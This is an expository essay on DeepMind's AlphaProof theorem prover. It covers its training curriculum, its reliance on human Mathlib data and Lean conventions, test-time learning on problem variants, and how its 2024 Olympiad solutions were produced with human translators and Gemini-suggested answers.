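Choosing statements at random would have spent half the attempts on ones the prover had already mastered, a waste that Lample and colleagues had also encountered. The weights almost eliminate this waste, but they are less effective at limiting attempts on statements that are too hard when there are many of them. With nine undecided statements for every interesting one, the undecided group would still take 47% of the attempts.

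The two lowest weights go to statements the prover has fully proved and those it has disproved. Proved statements come back occasionally, perhaps so that the prover doesn't forget how to prove them, but disproved ones never do. Many false statements were probably mistranslations, so dropping them keeps the prover from repeatedly practicing the same counterexample.

The matchmaker also limited how many simulations the prover could run in each attempt at a statement. The limit started at 250 and grew by a factor of 1.17 after each failure, up to a maximum of 16,000. It would be about 1,200 after ten failures and reach the maximum after 27. A statement that stayed undecided therefore got fewer but longer attempts. According to the notes in *AlphaProof Paper*, the aim was for the prover to solve the easy problems first and not waste time on impossible ones.

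DeepMind's engineers chose the weights and limits, much as AlphaZero's designers chose how many lines of play to examine. Nobody had to rank the problems by difficulty, because the prover's successes and failures determined the order. But the matchmaker could only select from existing statements, so it couldn't generate a slightly harder problem once the prover had settled everything within reach.

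### Human proofs during reinforcement learning

Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported that AlphaProof teaches itself by trial and error, "without human intervention". That describes the loop fairly, since no person had to pick the next problem, suggest a tactic or grade a proof. The loop did use human data, though. The supplementary file lists a "fraction SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) of 10% for the main reinforcement learning, drawn from the same set of 300,000 Mathlib pairs.

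The set of Mathlib pairs is small, so even with a 10% share, the learner had to use each pair many times. One million batches of 4,096 contain about 4.1 billion examples. If Mathlib pairs make up 10% of every batch, they account for about 410 million of those examples, or almost 1,400 uses of each of the 300,000 pairs. This is an estimate from the published settings, and DeepMind has not given a figure. On the same assumption, the prover trained on Mathlib pairs about 200 times as often during reinforcement learning as it had in the stage devoted to them.

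The other 90% came from a replay buffer, a store of the prover's own examples with room for 60 million pairs. If the buffer had been full from the start and never changed, the learner would have used each pair about 61 times. New proofs presumably kept replacing old ones, so the average was probably lower. The learner therefore used each human step at least 20 times as often as a typical step from the prover's own proofs.

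Repeating a pair has less effect as the network learns to predict it, though, because the learner changes the network most when the network gives the correct tactic a low probability. At a probability of 10%, the first part of the formula above is about 2.3. At 99% it is 0.01, and there is almost nothing left to learn. A network with 3 billion parameters could probably memorize much of a set of 300,000 short tactics long before the thousandth repetition. Once it had, the Mathlib pairs would mostly have kept the prover from drifting away from human Lean while it learned from its own proofs.

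Keeping human proof steps in the training data can still be important, because a prover that trains only on its own successes may come to rely on a few tactics that work often and lose others it will need later. Mathlib covers much of mathematics, whereas the translated problems may have been concentrated in certain areas, so the human steps could have helped the prover retain rarer skills. They could also have held it back by biasing it toward human habits where a different approach was better. DeepMind's decision to keep the human steps suggests the team expected some benefit, but it may just have been a precaution.

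There is good evidence that most of the examples in the main training were AlphaProof's own, but this doesn't show whether the prover could have reached the same level without the human data. Testing that would require training the same system with the share of human steps set to zero, and again without the Mathlib stage or without pre-training. The supplementary tables include no such runs. Every score they report comes from a prover that had been through both human stages and had continued to train on human steps.

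### Training on a single problem

AlphaProof also uses test-time reinforcement learning for problems that an ordinary search can't solve. The system generates a large set of variants of the problem and runs the training loop on them. The prover tries to prove or disprove each variant and learns from its successes, which may prepare it for the original problem. According to *alphaproof and the imo*, the changes to the network apply only to that problem.

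The variants that Google DeepMind called "self-generated" are written by a language model, not the prover. The notes in *AlphaProof Paper* say that this model rewords the problem thousands of times. The changes probably go beyond rewording. In a post on the Lean forum, Rute (2024) passed on examples from a podcast interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as restricting a statement to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. *DeepMind's latest* adds that some variants are more general than the original and others only loosely related to it.

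The a/b exercise is far too easy to need this treatment, but it shows how variants can help. A language model might write these three:

```lean
theorem special_case (a : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) :
    a + 1 / a ≥ 2 := by sorry

theorem three_terms (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a / b + b / c + c / a ≥ 3 := by sorry

theorem too_strong (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) :
    a / b + b / a ≥ 3 := by sorry
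```

The special case sets b to 1 and is true because (a − 1)² can't be negative. A prover that has found this square is close to finding (a − b)², which solves the original. The version with three terms is harder and may not help. The last one is false, because when a and b are both 1, the left side is only 2. Disproving it would still be useful practice, since it draws attention to the case a = b, where the two sides of the original inequality are equal.

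The abstract by Hubert and colleagues mentions millions of variants, while a summary of the paper gives hundreds of thousands. Either number is far more than a person could write for one problem. This is the closest AlphaProof came to generating its own problems. It eases the main weakness of the matchmaker's fixed stock, because the system can produce new statements close to the one it has not managed to prove. The variants still start from a problem that somebody else chose, and the language model that writes them learned from human text what a reasonable variation looks like.

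Earlier material makes up a larger part of the training here, 25% instead of 10%. It combines the Mathlib pairs with samples from the main reinforcement learning. The supplementary file doesn't give the proportions, so the human share could be anything up to a quarter. Using more earlier material makes sense if its purpose is to prevent forgetting. Hundreds of thousands of variants of one inequality are much narrower practice than the main training, and a prover that specialized completely might lose a general technique that the problem requires. The search limit also rises faster. It starts at 125 simulations and doubles with each failure, so seven failures would bring it to 16,000.

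Hubert and colleagues measured the results on a set of past Olympiad problems in Lean. They give the computing effort for each problem in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips working for a day.

| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time learning, 50 TPU-days | Test-time learning, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
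| Combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |

Scores were higher with test-time learning in all three subjects, but it used 100 times as much computing, 50 TPU-days compared with 12 TPU-hours. The table doesn't include an equally long search without the extra training, so some of the gain might have come from searching longer.

The earlier columns help a little in separating the effect of extra search from that of training on variants. In algebra, a 360-fold increase in compute, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, added 8.3 percentage points, while the 100-fold increase that came with test-time learning added 14.8. Longer searches usually bring diminishing gains, so training on variants probably accounts for much of the 14.8-point gain. Combinatorics shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with 2.3 points from the longer search and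 4.1 from test-time learning. In number theory, the longer search added 22.7 points and test-time learning added 9.0, a gain that extra search alone might have achieved.

Results on problems from the Putnam contest were similar, except in geometry. With 500 TPU-days of test-time learning instead of 12 TPU-hours of search, the score rose from 39.5% to 66.7% in number theory and from 16.7% to 38.9% in linear algebra, but fell from 39.5% to 35.0% in geometry. The geometry score after 2 TPU-minutes was only 4.3%. A rise from there to 39.5% is unusually large for search alone, so the 39.5% may be an error in the table.

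## What Lean and Mathlib carry over from human mathematics

All six AlphaProof proofs in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues begin with the line `import Mathlib`. This line gives each proof access to the whole library, including theorems and tactics that took people years to write. The steps of a proof may therefore contain human ideas even where the prover found every step by itself. How much they contain depends on what people put into Mathlib and how much the finished proof relies on it.

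### The kernel and the library

Lean's kernel carries over almost nothing from human mathematics. It enforces the rules of logic in the same way however important a theorem is. Other programs can do the same job. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* times various checkers on a 112-million-line export of the complete library. At least six of them accept it, the fastest in about a minute. If one checker can replace another without changing the result, the kernel's design can't be steering a prover toward any particular kind of mathematics.

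Mathematicians once argued over whether to accept the axiom of choice, which allows a proof to pick one element from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes the axiom as optional in Lean but used freely by Mathlib and its tactics.

Mathlib's contributors made choices that logic leaves open: which notions to define and in what form, which theorems were worth proving, what to call them, and which routine arguments to automate.

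### Who decides what goes into Mathlib

Mathlib began in the summer of 2017, when much of Lean's core library became a separate project. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl, at Carnegie Mellon University, led it at first. According to The mathlib Community, it grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines of code in about two years with no central organization. Contributors, many with a background in pure mathematics, worked on what they wanted to use, and the results were uneven. At the end of 2019, the topology folder had 17,382 lines and the number theory folder had 1,394. One user switched from Isabelle to Lean because Lean's type system suited the Gromov–Hausdorff space, in which each point is itself a space.

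The library is now more than ten times as large. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers converted about a million lines in ten months to move it from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is in effect a different language. In *2 million*, van Doorn (2025) announced that Mathlib had reached 2 million lines on October 28, 2025, and Kevin Buzzard replied that over 300,000 of them were said to be blank. The number of results is a better measure of size. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, and 770 contributors. Mathlib's statistics page lists 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors, lower figures that probably come from an earlier date.

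Every addition to Mathlib must be reviewed. Lean has already checked that the proofs are correct, so reviewers judge whether a definition has the right form, whether a result is in the right place, and whether the code follows the style guide. Baanen and colleagues explain that there are usually several ways to design a piece of the library, and that some are far easier to use than others. Anyone may comment on a proposed change, but only about 30 maintainers can approve it. At the time of the paper, about 1,500 proposed changes were open. For each theorem available to AlphaProof, a contributor had therefore thought it worth formalizing, and a maintainer had agreed that it belonged in the library.

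### Definitions and type classes

Mathlib's contributors like to state things as generally as they can. A manifold, for example, is a space that looks flat up close, like the Earth's surface. Textbooks usually introduce manifolds using the real numbers, but Mathlib's definition also allows the complex numbers or the p-adic numbers, which number theorists use. A theorem proved in this generality covers all these cases. The community also defined some notions, such as uniform spaces, mainly because they connect others. One theorem about uniform spaces can cover both metric spaces, where points have distances between them, and certain kinds of groups.

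General theorems are useful only if Lean can tell where they apply. This is the job of type classes, which record facts that mathematicians hardly ever write down, such as the fact that the integers form a ring. A ring is a system of numbers or other objects with addition, subtraction and multiplication that follow the usual laws. In a commutative ring, the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Here is a theorem about all commutative rings, followed by its use for integers:

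```lean
theorem square_of_sum {R : Type*} [CommRing R] (x y : R) :
    (x + y) ^ 2 = x ^ 2 + 2 * x * y + y ^ 2 := by ring

example (m n : ℤ) : (m + n) ^ 2 = m ^ 2 + 2 * m * n + n ^ 2 :=
  square_of_sum m n
```

The part in square brackets requires R to be a commutative ring. The second statement doesn't mention rings, so Lean has to establish that the integers form a commutative ring before it can apply the theorem. It searches declarations called instances and finds one in which somebody defined the operations on the integers and proved the commutative ring laws. By the time of the community's 2020 paper, a file that imported all of Mathlib had access to 4,256 instances.

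When a prover such as AlphaProof applies a general theorem to real numbers, it doesn't have to write out that the real numbers have an order, permit division and so on, because Lean supplies these facts. Textbook authors assume that their readers already know them. In Mathlib, people had to write them out once, and every proof since then has been able to use them.

### Conventions such as 1/0 = 0

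Some of Mathlib's definitions differ from ordinary mathematics on purpose. Lean's reference manual defines subtraction of natural numbers so that the result is never negative. Thus 2 − 3 is 0, and so is 8 − 20. Division by zero also gives 0. Lean accepts both of these:

```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
```

Newcomers often dislike these conventions. Boldt (2025) objected to them in a Lean forum discussion, *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, after finding them in a textbook on Mathlib. Jireh Loreaux suggested trying the alternative, a form of division that requires a proof that the denominator isn't zero. Writing 1/(2/3 + 4/5) this way requires proofs that 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5 are all nonzero. Other users said experience had led the community to the present convention, which they agreed wasn't perfect.

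The convention doesn't let anyone prove that 1 = 0. The usual trick proofs cancel a factor that equals zero, and Mathlib's cancellation theorem requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. But the convention can change what a statement means. For natural numbers, n − 1 + 1 = n fails at n = 0, where the left side is 1. A more surprising example is the Riemann zeta function, which has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics. In Mathlib its value there is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is a constant of about 0.577, because of how the definition interacts with 1/0 = 0. If this value were 0, some natural ways of writing the Riemann hypothesis in Lean would be false for a trivial reason. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, a collection of such oddities, describes most of them as artifacts of particular definitions in Mathlib.

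AlphaProof learned to use Mathlib's conventions. In a problem from the 2000 Putnam contest, positive numbers x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on have an infinite sum equal to a positive number A, and the task is to find the possible values of the sum of their squares. A human reader takes it for granted that the first sum converges, since otherwise it couldn't equal A. In Lean this needs an argument, because Mathlib assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge. AlphaProof's proof cites the library theorem that states this convention, `tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable`, and concludes that the sum must converge because it equals A, which isn't 0. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a choice that Mathlib's contributors made for convenience, and the same step wouldn't make sense in a library that had chosen differently.

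### Which ideas are whose in a two-step proof

The shortest proof in the supplement solves Problem 2 from the 2020 Olympiad. Suppose a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. The task is to show that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

The powers are the awkward part. AlphaProof removes them with the weighted inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. In its simplest form, this inequality says that the average of two non-negative numbers is at least the square root of their product. The weighted version, as Mathlib's *Mean value inequalities* page gives it, takes non-negative numbers z₁, z₂, … and non-negative weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1:

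z₁^w₁ · z₂^w₂ · … ≤ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

AlphaProof uses a, b, c and d both as the numbers and as the weights. They can serve as weights because they add up to 1. The result is

aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

It is now enough to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1. For example, when a = 0.4, b = 0.3, c = 0.2 and d = 0.1, this product is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, while the original expression is about 0.56.

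With the arguments about signs and two similar items left out, the whole proof consists of two tactics:

```lean
have' := Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted …
nlinarith [this …, pow_three (a-b), …, pow_three (1-a)]
```

The first brings in the inequality, and the second, `nlinarith`, does all the remaining algebra. It extends `linarith`, which tries to prove a claim by adding up multiples of inequalities it already has. Before this adding step, `nlinarith` makes two kinds of new inequality, according to the description in Mathlib's code, quoted in a reply to the forum discussion *How does nlinarith work?* (Tang, 2024). It states that each square in its input is nonnegative, and it multiplies the inequalities together in pairs.

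Here is how that helps. The proof has to multiply the bound on the powers by a + 2b + 3c + 4d, which equals

(a − b) + 3(b − c) + 6(c − d) + 10d.

None of these four terms is negative, because of the order of the numbers. `nlinarith` can multiply the bound by a − b, b − c, c − d and d separately, then add the results in the proportions 1, 3, 6 and 10. The tactic finds these proportions itself, so the prover doesn't have to work them out.

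The `pow_three` items are hints. Each states that x³ = x · (x · x), where x is a − b, b − c, c − d or 1 − a. This is true of every number, so it adds no information about the problem. The hints probably work because of a side effect. According to Mathlib's documentation, the tactic collects every term of the form x · x in its input, so mentioning (a − b)³ in this form gives it the fact that (a − b)² isn't negative. It can then multiply such facts by other inequalities to get the cubic terms it needs. A person would be unlikely to think of writing the hints this way, since Mathlib has a more direct theorem for squares, `sq_nonneg`.

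Here is how the work divides:

| Part of the proof | In the library | Chosen by the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the powers | The weighted inequality for four numbers | Using it here, with a, b, c and d in both roles |
| Checking signs | `linarith` | Which facts to prove |
| Remaining algebra | `nlinarith` and its search for a combination | The four hints |

The library's share is even larger than the table suggests. Mathlib has a version of the inequality for any finite collection of numbers, from which the versions for two, three and four follow. The four-number version exists because of this problem. Years before AlphaProof, someone contributed a human-written Lean proof of the 2020 problem to Mathlib's Archive, a collection kept alongside the main library. According to its message, that change, Mathlib's *feat(archive/imo): IMO 2020 Q2 (#4565)*, also adds the four-number inequality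 to the library to support the solution. With only the general version, AlphaProof would have had to present a, b, c and d as an indexed family and then unpack the resulting sums and products, which would have added steps and made the search harder.

The theorem's name also helps. `geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted` is almost a sentence, and Mathlib's contributors name most theorems the same way. A network that writes tactics as text can use such names to connect a theorem with its statement.

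This opening was not new either. The solution on AoPS Wiki's *2020 IMO Problems/Problem 2* page and the Archive proof both start with the same inequality and use it in the same way. One or both may have been in the pre-training data for AlphaProof's network. DeepMind doesn't say whether the 300,000 Mathlib steps include the Archive, so the Archive proof could have been among them too. AlphaProof's proof is therefore weak evidence that it could discover the first step unaided.

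The second step is better evidence of independence. The human proof described on Mathlib's *IMO 2020 Q2* page replaces 1 with (a + b + c + d)³ and compares the two sides after expanding. The cube contains the term a²(a + 3b + 3c + 3d), which is at least a²(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) because d ≤ b. Similar comparisons deal with b², c² and d². AlphaProof uses none of this and instead leaves the algebra to the tactic, supplying hints that happen to make it succeed. One would expect this kind of trick from a system that has tried the tactic millions of times.

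### Tactics and taste

Many tactics, like `nlinarith`, build in a good deal of mathematical judgment. Another is `simp`, which simplifies expressions by rewriting them with theorems from a chosen list. People decide which theorems go on the list and in which direction to use them. They have to choose carefully, because a rule like a/a = 1 is always valid in a group but requires a ≠ 0 in a system like the real numbers. Baanen and colleagues report that `field_simp`, a relative of `simp` for expressions with fractions, leaves such rules out for speed. A prover benefits from all these decisions just by calling `simp`. AlphaProof's proofs call it often, along with other general-purpose tactics such as `norm_num`, `aesop` and `omega`.

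Human conventions for writing proofs had much less effect. Mathlib uses dozens of linters, programs that flag problems such as bad layout and steps that do nothing. AlphaProof's longer proofs would set off many of them. In a proof about points on a sphere, it shows that a matrix of zeros has determinant zero, apparently for no reason. Elsewhere it writes `01` for 1, wraps tactics in extra brackets, and names a variable `and`. Lean accepts all of this. The prover had trained on tidy human proofs, but its later reward did not favor tidiness.

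### A map of the whole library

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps the library as a network of 308,129 declarations, mainly theorems and definitions, from the version of February 2, 2026. Each declaration links to the declarations it uses. For example, the short proof that n + k ≤ m + k would have a link to `Nat.succ_le_succ`. The network has 8.4 million links, or about 27 for each declaration. The paper compares this network with how people had organized the same material, in 7,563 files and in namespaces. A namespace is the first part of a name, such as `Nat` in `Nat.succ_le_succ`.

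Lean's compiler inserted 74.2% of the links automatically, so they don't appear in the text that people wrote. For example, when someone writes a + 0 = a, the compiler adds references to the declarations that specify which addition is meant and what kind of number 0 is. On average, only about 7 of the 27 links per declaration are visible in the source.

The three-quarters figure is better read as a measure of how much common knowledge a formal proof relies on, not as the share of the work done by a machine. The compiler chooses which declarations to insert, but mostly from those that people wrote for that purpose, such as the instance stating that the integers form a ring. A prover working in Lean also gets this knowledge automatically.

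The study also found that 50.9% of the links cross between namespaces. To see whether the human categories match the logical structure, the researchers used a program to group the declarations by their links alone. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), files and namespaces agreed fairly well, at 0.71, but namespaces matched the program's groups much less closely, at 0.34. People seem to file theorems where others will look for them, which isn't always near the results the proofs depend on.

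Links between namespaces don't make the human categories arbitrary, because branches of mathematics use one another. A theorem in number theory will often cite algebra however well the library is sorted. The 50.9% figure also depends on the method and the collection. A later reanalysis, *Technical Report*, recorded more kinds of link in a larger, newer collection and found that 78% crossed namespaces. Both figures support the claim that Mathlib is tightly interconnected.

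Counting links is also a poor way to find the important ideas. The second most cited declaration, with 69,580 links, is `Eq.refl`, the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a standard tool for Olympiad problems, isn't in the top 100. Li and colleagues studied one version of the library and inferred from it how people organize mathematics, without observing anyone at work. They leave open whether the network's shape comes from mathematics itself or from the way people currently produce it. The study doesn't cover AlphaProof, so it doesn't show which parts of the library the prover relied on.

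### What the library lacked, and what later versions broke

The most basic drawback of depending on Mathlib is that nobody can give a prover a problem whose concepts the library doesn't define. In the discussion that Wieser opened on the day of DeepMind's announcement in July 2024, Buzzard said that in his area even the statements of the interesting theorems and conjectures were "well beyond Lean". He works on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. He was leading a project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, partly because it would force people to write the missing definitions.

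AlphaProof can introduce new names inside a proof. In its solution to a 2018 Putnam problem about a function f on the plane, it defines `R` as the values of f along the line between two points. `R` is useful, but it is only shorthand for notions the library already has. For a subject such as the Langlands program, mathematicians would first have to build many layers of definitions.

People have since extended what Lean can express. Baanen and colleagues list recent research that mathematicians have formalized with Mathlib, including Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen's work on condensed mathematics, a new approach to topology and algebra. According to Lean's website, StatLib, for statistics, and EconLib, for economic theory, launched in June 2026. These examples show that the range of subjects is growing, but not how much of Buzzard's area can now be stated in Lean. The Fermat project was still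 under way when Li and colleagues published their study in 2026.

Contest problems mostly avoid this difficulty because they need few definitions. They are still affected by changes to Mathlib, since a proof that works today may fail in a later version. Three days after the Nature paper came out, Timothy Chow reported in a forum discussion (Wieser, 2025, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*) that he had copied AlphaProof's solution to the 2018 Putnam problem into Lean and got an error at the tactic `field_simp`. Alex Meiburg explained that `field_simp` had changed substantially since AlphaProof found the proof, and Wieser pointed to the older version of Lean that the paper had used.

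The theorem is still true, and the failure doesn't suggest that the original check was wrong. A tactic proof is a set of instructions for building a proof term, and the effect of one of those instructions had changed. Human proofs break this way too. Baanen and colleagues distinguish flexible tactics, such as `simp`, whose results vary with the library, from rigid ones, such as `apply`, which need the goal to have a particular form. Mathlib has a linter that warns against using a rigid tactic straight after a flexible one. AlphaProof did much the same in the proof that failed, where `field_simp` rearranges everything it can and the next line needs an exact form.

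A trained prover has the same weakness, because it has learned theorem names and tactic behavior from one version of the library. Mathlib's maintainers normally keep an old name working, with a warning, for several months after a change, and Lean has a new version every month. If a prover were never retrained, its knowledge of the language would gradually go out of date. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because the rules of chess stayed the same.

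### Is the library only the rules of the game?

People who compare AlphaProof with AlphaZero might reply that none of this counts as human data. AlphaZero had the rules of chess, and a prover needs rules too. Every theorem in Mathlib follows from the axioms and definitions, so a good enough prover could work out everything in the library for itself.

We can test this reply by imagining the library with parts deleted. Without the definition of powers of real numbers, nobody could state the 2020 Olympiad problem, just as nobody could set up a chess position without knowing the pieces. Definitions like this one do work as rules. Without the weighted inequality and `nlinarith`, the problem would still mean the same thing and the answer would still be a theorem, but AlphaProof would have to prove the inequality first and then do the algebra step by step. The inequality and the tactic are therefore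 aids to playing well, like a chess program's opening book.

The network study gives a rough idea of how much of Mathlib is help of this kind. Of its 8.4 million links, 8.1% come only from the statement of a theorem or definition, 43.9% only from a proof, and 48.0% from both. The proof-only links aren't needed to say what a theorem means. The division isn't clean, since something that one theorem needs only for its proof may appear in the statement of another, but it suggests that a large part of Mathlib is there to help people prove things.

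Even Mathlib's definitions are less like the rules of chess than they seem. Its contributors could have made 1/0 an error, or defined manifolds only for the real numbers. They chose the versions that made later proofs easier, after seeing how the alternatives worked in practice. The comparison with the rules of chess therefore applies only partly to definitions, and not to theorems or tactics. AlphaProof was far from learning without human data in the third sense, which concerns concepts and tools.

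Mathlib alone can't explain AlphaProof's success. Every other Lean prover could also use it in 2024, yet when AlphaProof was announced, Buzzard said it had beaten the previous best results by a wide margin.

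## The 2024 Olympiad: human help and the proofs themselves

The July 2024 Olympiad problems were new, so their solutions couldn't have been in the training data for AlphaProof's prover. This makes the contest a cleaner test than the 2020 inequality, which people had publicly solved years earlier.

Contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth up to seven points apiece. The table below abbreviates the six problems given in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024). In the table, ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number, and gcd means the greatest common divisor.

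| Problem | Subject | Task | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Find every real α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, for all positive n | AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | Find all positive whole numbers a and b for which gcd(aⁿ + b, bⁿ + a) is eventually constant | AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Show that the odd-numbered or the even-numbered terms of a certain sequence eventually repeat | Neither system |
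| 4 | Geometry | Show that two angles add up to 180° | AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Find how many attempts a snail needs to cross a board with hidden monsters | Neither system |
| 6 | Algebra | For a certain kind of function f, find the largest possible number of values of f(r) + f(−r) | AlphaProof |

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the four solutions and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42. According to Google DeepMind, gold medals started at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest.

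AlphaProof earned 21 of the 28 points, and AlphaGeometry 2 earned the other seven. AlphaGeometry 2 is a separate system that learned from computer-generated geometry problems and doesn't use Lean. It solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version. Its geometry language is much narrower than Lean and, as *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) acknowledges, can't express inequalities or problems in which the number of points varies.

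AlphaProof was far slower than the students. DeepMind reported that its systems took minutes on one problem, evidently the geometry one, and up to three days on the others. In the forum discussion that Wieser opened that day, Kevin Buzzard pointed out that the students would have solved many more problems given three days. The score is therefore good evidence of which problems AlphaProof could solve, but a poor comparison with a student's score under exam conditions.

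### Who did what

AlphaProof didn't start from the printed exam paper or find its answers unaided. The work on the problems outside geometry was divided as follows:

| Task | Done by |
|---|---|
| Stating the problems in Lean | People |
| Suggesting answers where a problem asked for one | Gemini 1.5 Pro, guided by hand-written examples |
| Ruling out wrong answers and proving the right one | AlphaProof |
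| Explaining the published proofs in comments | Lean experts |

People translated the problems because the formalizer wasn't reliable enough. It succeeded on the first try about 60% of the time, so if its mistakes were independent, it would have had about an 8% chance of translating all five non-geometry problems correctly.

A human translator might also unintentionally help a prover by choosing a form that suits a particular solution. Myers noticed that he wrote Lean statements differently when he also wrote a solution, because he split off conditions that he would need later. He suggested that formal contests for AI should fix their conventions in advance. The risk seems small for the three problems that AlphaProof solved, since each has a fairly direct translation.

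DeepMind also tried a system that reasoned in ordinary language, which needed no translation. The announcement says only that its results "showed great promise".

### Did AlphaProof get the answers in advance?

Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 each ask for an answer as well as a proof. The Lean statements that DeepMind published with its solutions already contain the answers, so some readers thought the human translators had supplied them.

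They hadn't. Heather Macbeth, a mathematician and Lean user, asked on the forum whether AlphaProof had worked in "easy mode", with the answer given, or "hard mode". Buzzard said it was hard mode, and that he would otherwise have been "ripping the claim to shreds". Wieser confirmed that the statements had a blank where the answer belonged. For Problem 1, a template of this kind looks roughly like this:

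```lean
theorem problem_1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _ := by sorry
```

The braces denote the set of all α that meet the condition, and the underscore is the blank. The correct answer is the set of even integers, which is written in Lean as `{α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}`.

If a system could fill the blank with anything, it could copy the left side of the equation, and the theorem would only be that a set equals itself. Lean would accept the proof, though nobody would count the result as an answer. Wieser mentioned some technical tricks that kept AlphaProof from changing the type of the equation, but a copy of the left side has the right type. Recognizing a proper answer takes some knowledge of what people expect, and here that knowledge came from Gemini.

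A reader in Wieser's later discussion quoted the Nature paper's description of the procedure. The team asked the public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for hundreds of candidate answers to each of the four problems. The model could run Python programs, for instance to try small cases, and its prompt included examples written by people. It found the correct answer to all four. DeepMind's announcement credits this work to a separate group, led by Alex Davies and Daniel Zheng.

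AlphaProof then had to find out which candidate was right. A forum user relayed Gowers' explanation that the system eliminated many of them with easy counterexamples. If Gemini had proposed "all integers" for Problem 1, for example, α = 1 and n = 2 would rule it out, because 1 + 2 = 3 isn't a multiple of 2. "All positive even integers" would fail because α = 0 also meets the condition.

Problem 6 is less simple. The answer is 2, meaning that f(r) + f(−r) can take two different values but never more. To rule out 1, AlphaProof needed a function for which this sum takes two values, such as f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where the sum is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. To rule out 3, it had to show that the sum never takes more than two values, which is the hardest part of the problem and much the same task as proving that 2 is correct.

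Guessing the answers was probably a small part of the work on these problems. The answer to Problem 2 is a = b = 1, the first pair most people would try. The answers to Problems 5 and 6 are 3 and 2, and a list of several hundred guesses could easily include every small whole number. But the guesses depended on human data, both the text Gemini learned from and the hand-written examples that showed it what an answer should look like.

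### The snail problem

Problem 5 concerns a snail called Turbo on a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. Turbo starts anywhere in the top row and tries to reach the bottom row by moving between neighboring cells. If he meets a monster, he returns to the top row for another attempt, remembering where that monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can reach the bottom row.

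The answer of 3 is surprising for a board with 2,023 columns, but most of the reasoning is short. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he meets its monster. Suppose it is in column j, away from the edges. Column j can't contain another monster, so he is safe once he reaches the cell directly below this one. He can get there from the left, going down column j − 1 and then across, or from the right, going down column j + 1 and then across. The third row has only one monster, which can't block both routes, so he succeeds by the third attempt. If the first monster is at the edge of the board, he needs a zigzag path, and the argument is longer.

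Two attempts may not be enough. The first cell he enters in the second row could contain a monster, and so could the first cell he enters in the third row on his next attempt.

People follow this easily because they already know what it means to have a strategy. Lean needs a definition. One could begin like this:

```lean
abbrev Cell := Fin 2024 × Fin 2023

structure Monsters where
  column : Fin 2022 → Fin 2023
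  distinct : Function.Injective column

def Strategy := List (List Cell × Option Cell) → List Cell
```

The first line describes a cell by its row and column. The next definition assigns each of the 2,022 monsters a different column. A strategy takes the record of earlier attempts, each with its path and the monster that ended it, and returns the next path. The translator must still require that paths start in the top row and move between neighboring cells, say where an attempt ends, and describe how the attempts follow one another.

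A small slip in translation can change the problem completely, and Lean would still accept the statement. In the correct version, one strategy must work for every arrangement of monsters. If a translator reversed the order and wrote that for every arrangement there is a strategy that works, the answer would be 1. With 2,022 monsters and 2,023 columns, some column is always empty, and a strategy chosen for that arrangement could go straight down it.

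DeepMind usually puts everything into a theorem's assumptions, which makes such a statement more awkward. *The formal-imo benchmark*, Google's published collection of Olympiad problems in Lean, follows the same style. This works well for a short definition, such as the property of f in Problem 6, but for the snail problem the assumptions would have to describe an entire game.

One forum user wondered why AlphaProof hadn't benefited from computers being good at simulating games. Wieser replied that a simulation can suggest a strategy but proves nothing unless it covers every possible response. Turbo's monsters can be arranged in 2,023! ways, a number with more than 5,800 digits, so a proof has to cover nearly all of them by general reasoning.

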